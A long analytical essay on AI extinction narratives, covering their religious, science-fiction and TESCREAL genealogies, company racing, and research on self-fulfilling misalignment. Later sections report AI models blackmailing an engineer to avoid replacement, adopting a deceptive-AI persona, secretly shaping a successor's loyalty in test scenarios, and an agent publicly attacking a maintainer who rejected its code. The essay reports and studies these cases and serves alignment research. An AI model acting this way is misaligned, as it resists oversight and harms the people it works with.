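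The sponsors' language partly supports Phillips. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* (2026) quotes the objection that "a handful of Big Tech CEOs" should not write their own rules, and Gebru says much the same about self-regulation. But the provisions Cappelletti describes don't specifically address pay, policing or surveillance. A department created to prevent humanity's disempowerment might test whether a model can escape its makers' control without checking whether it discriminates against Black housing applicants. Congress could give the department both jobs, and the critics would have good reason to press for that.

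Sanders didn't drop his older subjects. Giella reports that in a Senate speech in early December, he warned about the economy, job security, privacy, democracy and children's emotional well-being as well as the future of humanity. He also told Congress to listen to voters on data centres, who had passed 46 of 47 measures restricting them in the November midterms. Still, Giella presents the future of humanity as his ultimate concern, so Sanders seems to have changed the order of his priorities. A count of his bills, hearings and rallies on labour and data centres before and after September would be a much better guide to how his office spends its time than one speech.

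The data-centre votes are some evidence against the strongest version of the distraction claim. They came two months after the loudest extinction warnings so far, on an issue that Lennard had feared those warnings would push aside. But a vote on a data centre doesn't take time away from a hearing on superintelligence. Time in Congress is limited, so the Sanders and Casar bill has to compete there with any bill on wages or facial recognition.

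## Do the stories come from religion, science fiction and ideology?

Several scholars think the fear that Sanders took to Congress is much older than AI. Some trace it to the Book of Revelation, some to novels and films, and Gebru and Torres to a group of movements they link to eugenics. Critics often treat these histories as a reason to take extinction warnings less seriously, so it matters whether each history is accurate and whether an accurate history would discredit the warnings.

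### The religious parallel

Robert Geraci, a scholar of religious studies, did the most to develop the comparison with religion. *Apocalyptic AI* (Geraci, 2008) identifies three features of early Jewish and Christian apocalypses: believers feel alienated in the present world, long for a heavenly new one, and expect to live there in purified bodies. It finds the same pattern in popular books on robotics and AI by writers who resented the limits of the body and hoped to copy their minds into machines, where they would think better and, with enough copies, never die.

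Geraci was writing about people such as the roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who looked forward to all this. His three features therefore fit AI's optimists much better than the people who warn of extinction. The anthropologist Beth Singler has studied the fearful side too. In a 2019 article based on fieldwork among transhumanists and groups preoccupied with superintelligence, she described despair as well as hope about what was coming. A year later she examined tweets by people who felt "blessed by the algorithm", one of them for having a row to themselves on a long flight. Most were presumably joking, but religious language evidently comes easily to people who depend on a powerful system whose workings they can't see.

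Ruby Thelot's essay for the Social Science Research Council, *The AI Apocalypse* (2026), applies the comparison directly to "AI doomers". Thelot describes six steps that most religious stories of the end times share, and finds an AI version of each. The last column of the table below compares them with the argument of Yudkowsky and Soares, the best-known pessimists.

| Step | Thelot's AI version | Yudkowsky and Soares |
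|---|---|---|
| A soiled world | Flawed bodies and pressure on human intelligence | Human life as it is, which they want to save |
| Prophecy | AI will free people from their bodies | AI will kill everyone if anyone builds it |
| Tribulation | Lost jobs and social upheaval | Not needed |
| Threat to survival | Misaligned superintelligence | The same |
| Intervention | A technologist solves alignment | Governments forbid the training |
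| Utopia | Abundance and digital life for ever | Not part of the argument |

Only one row matches closely. The hopeful ending of "AI 2027" fits Thelot's pattern far better, because a few researchers get the AI under control just in time and people then settle the solar system.

Other features of extinction warnings fit badly with any apocalypse. Nobody is rewarded for believing, since believers die with everyone else, and the machine isn't punishing anyone's sins. Above all, the people giving the warnings want governments to prevent the disaster, whereas in Revelation the faithful can prepare for the end but can't stop it. The Book of Jonah is a closer match, because the prophet announces that Nineveh will be destroyed, the city repents, and God spares it. The folklorist Daniel Wojcik uses the term "avertive" for beliefs that a predicted catastrophe can be prevented.

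Once the pattern includes dangers that people can avert, it also fits correct warnings. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that gases used in spray cans and refrigerators would damage the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet light. Governments agreed in 1987 to cut production of the gases, and the layer is now recovering. That story has a prophecy, a threat and a rescue. Thelot's own example of a secular rescue, in which scientists work out at the last second how to divert an asteroid, also involves a real hazard.

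In *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI*, Geraci claims that the belief in transcendent machines and uploaded minds results from Jewish and Christian ideas about the apocalypse, and does not merely resemble them. If that is right, the belief should be rarer where those religions have had less influence. Geraci's later book compares India with the United States, which is the right kind of test, although people in both countries watch the same Hollywood films. An extract in ThePrint, *Science borrowed salvation from Christianity. Then came new religious movement—Apocalyptic AI*, traces the hope of salvation through technology to Christian theology. But this too is a history of the hope, and a person can fear a machine without having expected it to save them.

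### Who had the idea first, novelists or engineers?

In *Robots and the Sacred in Science and Science Fiction*, Geraci observes that characters in novels and films both fear intelligent machines and are drawn to them. He compares this to the awe believers feel before God, as the theologian Rudolf Otto described it in 1917.

Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal, who study ideas about AI at Cambridge, found a similar pairing on a larger scale in their 2019 survey of 300 works of fiction and non-fiction. They identified four hopes, each with a matching fear. People hope to live much longer, but fear losing their humanity. They hope for a life without work, but fear becoming useless. They hope machines will satisfy their desires, but fear that humans will then no longer need one another. They also hope AI will give them power over others, but fear that it will turn on them. In each pair, much depends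 on whether people keep control.

Extinction warnings belong with the last of these fears, so they repeat a familiar plot. In Karel Čapek's 1920 play *R.U.R.*, which introduced the word "robot", artificial workers wipe out almost the entire human race. People who already know this plot may need less evidence to believe it. Cave and Dihal, with Kate Coughlan, also asked a representative sample of British adults about eight common visions of AI. Only two, an easier life and a longer one, caused more excitement than concern.

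There is also direct evidence that scientists took ideas from fiction writers. In 1951 Alan Turing said that we should expect machines to take control at some stage, and referred his audience to Samuel Butler's *Erewhon*, an 1872 novel in which a society destroys its machines for fear of being overtaken by them. When I. J. Good described the intelligence explosion in 1965, he remarked that people outside science fiction seldom discussed how to control an ultraintelligent machine, and that it was "sometimes worthwhile to take science fiction seriously". A 1993 essay by Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction novelist, popularized the word "singularity" for the moment when machines surpass us.

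Scientists also influenced science fiction. Good advised Stanley Kubrick on *2001: A Space Odyssey*, so scientists had some influence on the film's murderous computer, and they later had to respond when their warnings were compared to it.

The novelist Charles Stross thinks technologists take science fiction far too seriously. In a December 2023 essay, he complained that billionaires were trying to build the science fiction they grew up on, although it was written to entertain. Writers need conflict and a plot that keeps moving, and a future chosen to provide them is unlikely to be a good forecast. Yudkowsky made much the same point in 2007 when he warned against treating films as evidence. Technologists still borrow from science fiction, at least for names. OpenAI and its partners called their $500 billion data-centre project Stargate, which is also the title of a science fiction franchise.

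Čapek's robots rebel because they resent their masters, and fictional machines generally have similar human motives. Bostrom's argument for extinction, however, does not depend on such a motive, so Čapek's play has no bearing on whether the argument is right. Čapek's influence is easier to see in newspaper headlines about machines that "turn on" us.

### The seven parts of TESCREAL

Gebru and Torres look for a more recent origin. In "The TESCREAL bundle" (*First Monday*, 2024), they asked why so many companies were trying to build artificial general intelligence. According to Jaiswal's *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2025), they read the leading figures' writings, followed journalists' reports on money and projects, and drew on histories of eugenics and transhumanism. They concluded that seven overlapping ideologies drive the race to build this technology. The acronym lists them in roughly the order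 they appeared.

| Ideology | Central idea | Link to AI |
|---|---|---|
| Transhumanism | Use technology to enhance the human body and mind | Superintelligence would speed this up |
| Extropianism | Perpetual progress and self-transformation, from the late 1980s | Its mailing list included Bostrom and Yudkowsky |
| Singularitarianism | A coming leap in machine intelligence is good, and people should help it along | Yudkowsky held this view in 2000 |
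| Cosmism (modern) | Humans merge with technology and spread through the universe | Ben Goertzel, who popularised the term "AGI", wrote its manifesto |
| Rationalism | Learn to reason better | Yudkowsky founded its main website, LessWrong, in 2009 |
| Effective altruism | Use evidence and calculation to do the most good | Its donors pay for much AI safety research |
| Longtermism | Influencing the far future is a key moral priority | Extinction would prevent all future lives |

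On this account, people who want to stop AI and people who want to accelerate it both expect a technological paradise, but disagree about how likely AI is to kill us first. Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, which Torres wrote in June 2023, calls this a new secular religion whose followers gave up on God and then decided to build him. It quotes Yudkowsky saying that if enough people survived a war fought to prevent AGI, there would still be "a chance of reaching the stars someday". So he does have a utopia in mind, even if his argument about extinction doesn't depend on it.

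According to Religion News Service's *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race?* (2026), Torres left the evangelical faith of their childhood, found that transhumanism filled "a religion-shaped hole", and now calls themself an "ardent apostate". The charge that the movement is a religion also appeals to some believers. Sammons (2026), in *Meet TESCREAL, Silicon Valley's New Faith*, written for a Catholic magazine, calls it "an ape of Catholicism". A Catholic who says this thinks AI people have the wrong religion, rather than objecting to religion itself.

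People who feared AGI have repeatedly helped to start the companies that are building it, through personal influence and money, and any history of the subject ought to explain why. Sam Altman has said that Yudkowsky got many people interested in AGI and played an important part in the decision to start OpenAI. Jaan Tallinn, who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, was an early investor in DeepMind. Many of the founders of Anthropic and some of its first backers had ties to effective altruism, and Torres calls Anthropic "essentially an EA company".

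The science journalist Adam Becker, who trained as an astrophysicist, covers many of the same people in *More Everything Forever* (2025). He describes a belief in salvation by technology that reduces every problem to an engineering problem and suits the business interests of those who hold it. But much of the book examines whether the promises could come true. Becker argues that a city on Mars, uploaded minds and endless growth all face serious physical or biological obstacles, and these objections don't depend on who first made the promises.

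### The line from eugenics

The most serious part of the charge is that the bundle descends from eugenics, the movement to improve the human stock by controlling who has children. Gebru and Torres distinguish two waves of eugenics, the first of which began with Francis Galton in the nineteenth century and lasted until the 1970s. The second began in the 1990s, when genetic engineering made it seem possible to improve people within a single generation. They place the seven ideologies in the second wave.

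As evidence for the descent, they first cite Julian Huxley, the biologist who popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957 and was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962. They also point to present attitudes, including a preoccupation with IQ and support for Charles Murray, known for his claims about race and intelligence. Torres cites a racist email that Bostrom sent to the Extropian mailing list in the 1990s, and says Bostrom later apologised for the slur in it but did not retract the claim about race. Torres also cites a former effective altruist's report in Vox that the movement's leaders had tested a scorecard that deducted points from members with an IQ below 120.

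Torres also quotes a passage in which Bostrom includes, among possible existential risks, the chance that less intellectual people will have more children until the species becomes "less brainy but more fertile". The passage is ugly, and it does sound like the first wave. But Torres leaves out what comes next in the 2002 paper, where Bostrom says that IQ scores had in fact been rising, and that natural selection works too slowly for this to matter much before other technologies overtake it.

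The quotations are good evidence that some influential people in these circles hold, or have held, offensive views about intelligence. They are weaker evidence about the circles as a whole, because Gebru and Torres selected them and didn't compare them with what, say, physicists or economists of the same age have written. They have almost no bearing on the danger from AI, since Huxley's politics are not evidence about whether a company will lose control of its software.

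*Whose Safety?* (2026) argues that utopias supposedly meant for all humanity were never imagined with Black people in mind, and that harms to Black people are missing from the rules AI companies use to decide when a risk requires them to act. This form of the charge is easier to check, because anyone can read those rules and see which harms they cover. A company could add the missing harms whatever its view of transhumanism.

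Gebru and Torres also make an engineering argument that doesn't depend on the history. As Jaiswal summarises it, nobody can design a proper safety test for a system meant to do anything at all, because it has no defined use. They want developers to build well-defined systems for particular purposes. Many risk researchers would agree with at least the point about testing. Unfortunately, the public usually hears the argument alongside the history involving Julian Huxley.

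### Does TESCREAL lump together people who disagree?

Seth Lazar, a philosopher at the Australian National University, told Religion News Service that the TESCREAL account is "highly polemical" and leaves out other strands in the history of AI. Torres answered that whether it is polemical is "in the eye of the beholder" and that people have good reason to be upset, but this doesn't address the missing strands. The scientists who proposed the 1956 summer project that gave AI its name hoped to simulate every feature of intelligence before most of the seven ideologies existed. Gebru and Torres concede that not everyone who works on AGI shares these worldviews.

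The label is also loosely defined. Truthdig's article first defines a "TESCREAList" as someone who endorses most or all of the seven ideologies, which means at least four, and later as anyone "linked to more than one" of them. The later definition would include a person who reads LessWrong and gives to malaria charities on the advice of effective altruists.

*The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, by Ozy Brennan, gives the fullest version of the complaint. Brennan belongs to the rationalist community and wrote it for Asterisk, a magazine with ties to effective altruism, so this is an insider's defence. Brennan grants that the idea has some use. Yudkowsky and Marc Andreessen disagree about almost everything, but both assume that human minds aren't unique, that AI will shape the future more than nearly any other technology, and that our descendants should spread to the stars. An outsider who doesn't know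 this will find their quarrel baffling. Brennan objects when Torres treats anyone who accepts one of these ideas as accepting all of them, since plenty of effective altruists worry about AI without being transhumanists.

By May 2026 Brennan was stressing the differences more. Brennan told Religion News Service that Andreessen expects AI to change the world roughly as the internet did, while many safety advocates think it could kill everyone or make people immortal. *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (2025), a study of how AI executives talk, also finds that longtermism can lead one person to conclude that AGI is too dangerous to build and another that humanity's future requires it. If so, knowing that someone holds this ideology doesn't tell us much about which policies they will favor.

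Longtermism is the most important part of this charge because its arithmetic can seem to justify anything. Bostrom has estimated that the future could contain at least 10⁵⁸ people living in computer simulations. If so, reducing the risk of extinction by one part in 10⁴⁰ would save 10¹⁸ lives on average, which is hundreds of millions of times the number of people now in severe poverty. Torres asks what could be forbidden if the stakes are that high.

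Brennan replies that hardly anyone behaves this way, and that the people who worry about AI think the danger is near and large. This reply holds if the probability of extinction is high. Evan Hubinger's figure of 10 percent within a decade implies 800 million expected deaths among the eight billion people now alive, which is alarming even without counting future people. At one in a million, the expected number of deaths is 8,000, and only a longtermist would still put AI ahead of malaria. So Brennan goes too far in saying that "the philosophy doesn't really enter into it." The philosophy matters when the probability is small, so critics who think the probability is tiny are right to ask about the philosophy.

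Torres, though a critic of these narratives, also believes that the race to AGI leads to human extinction, or at best to a future in which our species is "sidelined, marginalized, disempowered and eliminated". Brennan quotes an earlier essay in which Torres called global catastrophe "almost certainly a matter of when rather than if" unless technology slows down. Torres has a background in transhumanism, so if such a background discredited a warning, it would discredit Torres's too.

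### Deep hype and wishful worries

Some sociologists explain the stories by how they currently benefit the people who tell them. In *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, Belsunces Gonçalves (2025) observes that ordinary hype ends in disappointment when the product arrives. "Deep hype" avoids this by promising to transform civilisation at some undefined date, so nobody can check the promise yet and investors stay interested.

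He lists nine kinds of uncertainty that sustain the promise of AGI, including what it is, when it will come and how it will make money. In one of his examples, Dario Amodei said in 2024 that AGI could arrive as early as 2026, or much later, a forecast that is hard to prove wrong. In another, OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly agreed to define AGI by profits of at least $100 billion, which would make it a financial milestone rather than a technical one.

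Belsunces Gonçalves uses the term "sociotechnical fictions" for imagined technologies that people describe in white papers, hearings and blog posts as if they were nearly facts, and that audiences accept because they sound like science. These fictions are related to sociotechnical imaginaries, which are broader and more settled. Sheila Jasanoff and Sang-Hyun Kim developed that concept in 2009 by comparing nuclear power in the United States and South Korea. American officials saw nuclear energy as a danger that a responsible state must contain, while South Korean officials saw it as a means of national development, and each country built institutions to match. The physics was the same in both countries, so an imaginary can shape policy even when nobody has the facts wrong.

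Extinction fits awkwardly into this theory, because Jasanoff defines imaginaries as visions of desirable futures. Belsunces Gonçalves addresses this with the historian David Brock's phrase "wishful worries", meaning worries about problems it would be nice to have. Belsunces Gonçalves also repeats the distraction claim and adds that talk of existential risk lets technology leaders pose as guardians of humanity. Brock's phrase suits a company that worries its product is too powerful, but not people who are worried enough to want the product banned.

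The paper is a theoretical reading of statements by AI leaders, and it doesn't measure whether uncertainty brought in money. It also makes mistakes that affect its argument. Its account of how alarm spread in 2023 places the letter calling for a pause six days after Sam Altman's Senate testimony, but the letter appeared in March and Altman testified in May. It lists Geoffrey Hinton among "cyberlibertarians" who oppose democratic regulation, although Hinton has called for governments to regulate AI. It also takes for granted that AGI isn't technically feasible, but if it is, some of what the paper calls fiction was early forecasting.

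Some of the promises can be checked. In 2011 Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, gave AGI a 50 percent chance of arriving by 2028, and people will soon be able to judge that forecast if they can agree on a definition of AGI. "AI 2027" is even further from deep hype, because its dated predictions have already been scored.

### When the origin of a belief is evidence

The genetic fallacy is rejecting a belief because of where it came from. In 1931 Georges Lemaître, a physicist and Catholic priest, proposed that the universe began as a single "primeval atom". The astronomer Fred Hoyle suspected that the idea drew too heavily on Genesis. In 1965 radio astronomers reported faint radiation left over from the early universe, and Lemaître turned out to be broadly right.

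Thelot's essay commits the fallacy fairly openly when it infers from the AI stories' resemblance to older apocalypses that the warnings are "of less concern in the making of policy". The resemblance counts against a warning only if false warnings resemble older apocalypses more often than true ones do. Suppose that 80 percent of false warnings do, and 60 percent of true ones. Someone who had given a warning a 10 percent chance of being true should then lower the figure to about 7.7 percent, so the resemblance does little to refute the warning.

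Thelot also mentions a list of more than 200 failed predictions of the end of the world, and Geraci, in *Engineering Prophecies*, says that prophetic books have a poor record. This is better evidence, because it concerns how well a method works. It applies to anyone who arrives at a date by interpreting scripture, and perhaps to anyone confident of a date. It is weak evidence about people who reason from how AI systems behave in tests, and such a list could never include a correct prediction of human extinction.

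The origin of a belief matters much more when people are asked to trust a group's judgement. Imagine that 1,000 students hear the argument for AI extinction and 50 are convinced. Forty of the convinced students go to a weekend workshop, along with five of the unconvinced. At the workshop, 89 percent of attendees believe in the danger, which looks to them like a consensus, but only 5 percent of the students who heard the argument accepted it. Carlsmith's admission that he mostly discusses the subject with people who already worry about it suggests that this kind of selection happens.

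People who talk mainly to one another also tend to make the same mistakes. If the errors of *n* forecasters have an average correlation of *r*, their combined forecast is worth about

*n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

independent ones. With 100 forecasters and a correlation of 0.5, that comes to about two. *Whose Safety?* describes AI safety researchers as a community with shared commitments, shared methods and overlapping funders, which are exactly the conditions that push *r* up. Brennan describes parties in the San Francisco Bay Area where half the guests think the other half are driving humanity extinct. That is a fierce disagreement about what to do, but both halves seem to have accepted that extinction is a serious possibility.

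The critics Bender, Gebru and Hanna are colleagues or co-authors who recommend one another's work, so their agreement is also weaker evidence than agreement among independent critics would be.

*Views on AI aren't binary -- they're plural* (2023) records another explanation from some critics, that elites fixate on extinction because it is the only harm from AI likely to reach them. This may well help explain who worked on the subject in its early years, but it explains less now that about two in three Americans tell pollsters they see at least a moderate risk.

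The best way to check for selection is to look at people who came to the worry for other reasons. Hinton spent decades on neural networks without belonging to any of the seven movements, and for most of that time he thought machines smarter than people were a long way off. He changed his mind in 2023 for a technical reason. Thousands of copies of a digital model can each learn something different and then share it by averaging their connection strengths, whereas people have to share what they know slowly, in words. Hinton began to suspect that this makes digital intelligence better than human intelligence. Yoshua Bengio says that ChatGPT's abilities made him rethink how soon human-level AI might come.

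Neither man reached his view entirely independently, since both had heard the arguments of Bostrom and others long before they accepted them. Researchers who changed their minds in the other direction also get less publicity. A proper test would be to survey a random sample of AI researchers about when they first took the danger seriously, what persuaded them, and whom they knew at the time. Still, the two careers are hard to reconcile with the idea that only transhumanist hopes could make someone fear AI. Critics can also examine Hinton's reason without knowing anything about him.

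*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) takes that approach and disputes the leading arguments for existential risk from AI on their merits. It also makes a point missing from the genealogies. Many longtermists name AI as the greatest threat to humanity's future this century, so if the arguments about AI fail, the case for longtermism weakens too, and poverty, global health and climate change look more pressing by comparison. A critic of longtermism might therefore do better to dispute the argument about power-seeking machines than to trace its supporters through old mailing lists.

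## What harm might the stories themselves do?

Sam Altman credited Eliezer Yudkowsky in a tweet with a part in the founding of OpenAI and said he had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". Altman was probably teasing Yudkowsky, who wants AGI development stopped. But if Altman was even partly right, twenty years of warnings have brought the danger closer, which is worse for the people who gave them than being ignored.

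### A reason to build it first

People who worried about superintelligence and people who wanted to build it met at the same events. In 2010 Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg went to the Singularity Summit, a conference run by Yudkowsky's institute, hoping to persuade the investor Peter Thiel to fund their new company, DeepMind. Thiel invested, and Google bought DeepMind in 2014. That summer Elon Musk, who did not want Google to control AI, recommended Bostrom's *Superintelligence* on Twitter and called AI potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons.

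In February 2015 Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Three months later he emailed Musk. He thought it almost certainly impossible to stop people from developing AI, and if it was going to happen anyway, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". They and several others announced OpenAI that December. (The email became public through Musk's later lawsuit against the company.)

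In *Empire of AI* (2025), a history of OpenAI, the journalist Karen Hao notes that Altman's language about danger closely followed Musk's, and suspects that Altman was courting Musk. If so, Altman's own feelings matter less than Musk's fear, which brought the company its most famous backer. Hao also compares the AI companies to colonial empires, which justified their expansion by pointing to a wicked rival. OpenAI's rival was at first Google and is now more often China. By 2023 Altman was writing that a misaligned superintelligence or "an autocratic regime with a decisive superintelligence lead" could do the world grievous harm (quoted in Gizmodo's *The AI Doomers Who Are Playing With Fire*).

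Anthropic's founders used the argument against OpenAI, which they had left. The company calls its position "a calculated bet" that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have developers who care about safety at the frontier. Musk then used the argument against all the other developers. In March 2023, he both signed the letter calling for a pause and registered his own AI company, xAI.

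A founder who goes from "this could kill us" to "we should build it first" must also believe that nobody can stop the technology and that his own company will handle it more carefully than the others. Those two beliefs don't come from the scenarios, and some of the people behind the scenarios argued the opposite. In 2013, Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled an AI race in which teams can go faster by skimping on safety, and found that extra teams can make a disaster more likely. In the book that alarmed Musk, Bostrom also warned about races and recommended collaboration.

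People who publish warnings have some duty to consider how ambitious people will respond, and the atomic bomb offers a precedent. In 1939 Albert Einstein and Leo Szilard warned President Roosevelt that Germany might build one, and their warning helped start the American project. Germany never came close to building a bomb, and the United States dropped its bombs on Japan after Germany had surrendered.

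### Would it have happened anyway?

Large language models would quite possibly have reached the public without OpenAI, though later. Google's researchers published the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, in 2017, and Google had a capable chatbot, LaMDA, before ChatGPT existed but kept it from the public. Less than four months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Google opened its own chatbot, Bard, to users. So OpenAI changed how soon a cautious competitor released its work, and probably how much investment followed. It is much harder to argue that large language models would not exist without OpenAI.

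Anthropic's early conduct is a more awkward case for the critics. It trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. After ChatGPT's release, the company entered the market and became one of the leaders.

Whether a careful new company makes people safer depends on how its arrival affects its competitors. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the chance of catastrophe is 20 percent if the existing companies carry on undisturbed. If the newcomer joins and wins the race, the chance falls to 15 percent. But its presence makes the others hurry, so if one of them wins, the chance rises to 25 percent. The newcomer then has to win more than half the time to reduce the danger, and a company with three or four serious competitors can't easily claim odds that high.

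Anthropic replies that it can improve its rivals without beating them, which Dario Amodei calls a "race to the top". In September 2023 it published a policy that tied stronger safeguards to more dangerous abilities, and within about eight months OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published similar policies. Anthropic did influence its rivals' written policies, but companies can revise those, as Anthropic did when it dropped its promise to pause.

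The belief that nobody can stop the technology has also weakened among the people who relied on it. In April 2025 Amodei wrote, "We can't stop the bus, but we can steer it." But his November 2026 plan includes a compulsory waiting period, which makes sense only if AI can be slowed down.

Many risk researchers make the critics' complaint in stronger language. Yudkowsky wrote in 2021 that nothing else Musk had done could make up for how badly the launch of OpenAI "trashed humanity's chances of survival". Coxon's resignation and the Center for AI Safety's statement against Anthropic were both about racing. People still disagree about how much the stories are to blame. The founders' own words are good evidence that fear was among their motives, but poor evidence of how much it mattered, since they also hoped to get rich, do famous science and cure diseases, and any of those might have been enough.

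### How a model could learn from stories about itself

AI systems might also pick up bad behaviour from text in which AI behaves badly. This possibility follows from how developers train them. In pretraining, a network learns to predict text that includes *2001: A Space Odyssey*, thousands of blog posts about scheming machines, and "AI 2027". If a prompt describes an AI that has just learned that its engineers plan to shut it down, the network can draw on plenty of such text to predict what the AI does next.

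Developers then train the model to play a helpful character. But this training can't cover every situation, and where it doesn't, the model may fall back on what it learned earlier. Risk researchers call the result self-fulfilling misalignment.

A model can learn a behaviour from descriptions of it, without any examples. Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem* describes an experiment with an invented chatbot called Pangolin. Researchers trained a model on sentences stating that Pangolin answers in German and that a company called Latent makes Pangolin. When a prompt identified the model as Latent's AI, it answered in German.

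Something similar has happened by accident. In a report on Claude 4, Anthropic wrote that during training the model sometimes took on the character of a deceptive AI from the company's own research, likely because it had been trained on the published transcripts. Since the likely source was a safety experiment rather than fiction, banning gloomy science fiction would not have helped.

Alexander Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, told the publication Transformer that much of the misbehaviour seen so far in AI models is suspiciously close to what people had predicted online. Those people may have predicted well, researchers may find only what they look for, or the predictions may have ended up in the training data and caused the behaviour. Turner thought this last mechanism was likely real but called the whole subject "pretty hypothetical". Testing it required training models that differed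 only in the text about AI in their training data.

### Adding and removing the bad AIs

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained four models, each with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable connection strengths in a network), which is small by current standards. Each model was trained on about 550 billion tokens, or fragments of words. The first was trained on ordinary web text. For the second, the researchers used a blocklist to remove nearly all text about AI, along with text about hostile non-human minds such as HAL 9000, which cut about 9 percent of the total. The third and fourth were trained on ordinary text plus millions of machine-written documents, about 1 percent of the total, in which AIs behaved badly for the third model and well for the fourth.

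The researchers then gave the models 4,174 short scenarios, each with one acceptable action and one misaligned action that would help an AI keep or gain power. In one scenario, adapted from "AI 2027", the model is asked to design its successor and could make the successor secretly loyal to itself. The added documents dealt with situations like those in 2,671 of the scenarios. The researchers held out the other 1,503 to test whether any effect would spread to situations the documents didn't cover.

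| What the model read | Misaligned choices, topics in the added documents | Misaligned choices, topics kept back |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Stories and articles about bad AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Stories and articles about good AIs added | 9% | 6% |

The good documents had by far the largest effect, which extended to topics they didn't cover. The evidence that bad documents do harm is much weaker, since they raised the rate of bad answers by six points on the topics they covered and not at all on the rest. A model choosing at random would score 50 percent on these questions, so 51 percent may reflect random choice more than a tendency to choose bad answers.

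The filtered model is better evidence for the critics, because it chose the misaligned action much less often than the model trained on the ordinary web. But the filter removed cheerful advertising and neutral news about chatbots as well as extinction warnings. The result therefore implicates public discussion of AI as a whole, and it can't show how much of the effect came from Yudkowsky or *The Terminator*.

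All four models then went through the same further training as assistants. When also instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model chose the misaligned action 34 percent of the time, and the model pretrained on documents about good AIs did so 9 percent of the time. Oddly, the model pretrained on documents about bad AIs now did better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that bad behaviour may be easier to train out of a model that has been pretrained on many examples of it. When they added the documents about bad AIs only near the end of pretraining, some of the harm lasted through the further training.

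The researchers acknowledge several limits. Choosing between two written options is not the same as acting, and models this small can't do the long tasks in which misbehaviour would matter. They trained each version only once because each run was expensive, and they left out the reinforcement learning on reasoning that leading companies now use. Adding the good documents also lowered scores on tests of general ability by two to four percentage points on average.

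### Stories that helped Claude

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) used larger models and a more dramatic test. In 2025 Anthropic had put models in a fictional company where an engineer planned to replace them and they found evidence of his affair. Claude 4 often blackmailed him. Anthropic's researchers concluded that their training had mostly failed to cover such behaviour, rather than accidentally rewarded it. Nearly all their safety training consisted of ordinary chat, while the test gave the model tools and let it act alone. They think Claude treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and continued it as such stories usually go.

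A related test, about sabotaging research, supports this. The model behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. The safety training seems to have been tied partly to the name Claude, so the model could still act like an AI in a film when the AI was called something else.

So the researchers wrote new stories, or had a model write them, in which AIs acted on the principles in Claude's constitution, Anthropic's account of how Claude should behave. None of the stories were aimed at the blackmail test. Some modelled good mental health, with characters who set boundaries and stayed calm in hard conversations. Training on such stories together with documents about the constitution cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent. Adding about 12,000 stories to the documents reduced misbehaviour by a factor of 1.3 to 3 compared with training on the documents alone.

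The experiment doesn't show where the bad expectations came from. Kutasov and colleagues say the source was "most likely" science fiction, but they didn't test this by removing the science fiction and training again. Stories also weren't the most efficient remedy. Conversations in which Claude advised *people* on ethical dilemmas brought misbehaviour on their tests close to zero with far less text.

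Good scores on these tests don't settle the matter either. Anthropic (2026) looked for such failures again that summer, in simulations with leading models from six companies, and still reported new ones. It also described a real case in which a human maintainer of the software library matplotlib rejected an agent's code and the agent published an attack on him to make him change his mind.

### Does that make the warnings foolish?

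After the Hugging Face break-in, Casey Newton argued in Platformer that if science fiction in the training data proves self-fulfilling, "that should make us more worried, not less." He was answering people who treat self-fulfilling misalignment as a joke at the risk researchers' expense, in which the machines were harmless until worried people wrote down instructions for being dangerous. He is right about the risk. A company that can't keep *The Terminator* from influencing its product doesn't have firm control of it, and the next bad influence may be something nobody thought to look for.

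The joke is also hard to reconcile with the view that language models only recombine their training text. A critic who holds this view has more reason than most to expect trouble when a model trained on text about machines deceiving their makers gets access to real computers.

A science fiction writer who commented on Transformer's article made the opposite objection. The writer argued that fictional machines resist being switched off because resistance helps with almost any goal, and that real ones would work this out on their own. This is Bostrom's instrumental convergence again, and if it is right, filtering the training text won't stop machines from resisting shutdown. The filtered model's 31 percent is consistent with this, though a model that small may have been guessing on many of those questions.

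According to *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026), Evan Hubinger of Anthropic thinks the problem may become far worse once models classify themselves as superhuman AIs. A great deal of text now describes everyday chatbots being polite and useful, but text about superintelligence is mostly about disaster. A model that came to classify itself as superintelligent would therefore have few good examples to draw on.

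The experiments give people little reason to stop writing about extinction. A blogger who keeps quiet removes only one page from trillions of words, whereas companies choose their models' training text and can filter it, label it or outweigh it with other material. Tice and colleagues got better results from adding good examples than from removing bad ones. There is a stronger case for keeping detailed accounts of how researchers catch misbehaving models out of the training text, since a model could use them to avoid being caught.

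### The attack on Sam Altman's home

The most serious accusation against the stories is that they lead people to violence. It rests mainly on one case, which no court had tried as of July 2026.

The U.S. Attorney's Office in San Francisco alleges in *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* that on 10 April 2026 Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, threw a Molotov cocktail at the home of an AI company's chief executive, whom he had come to kill. It alleges that he then went to the company's headquarters, struck the glass doors with a chair and said he would burn the place down and kill anyone inside. According to the office, police found kerosene, a lighter and a document called "Your Last Warning", which argued against AI, advocated killing company heads and listed names and addresses. Neither the executive, Altman, nor anyone else was hurt.

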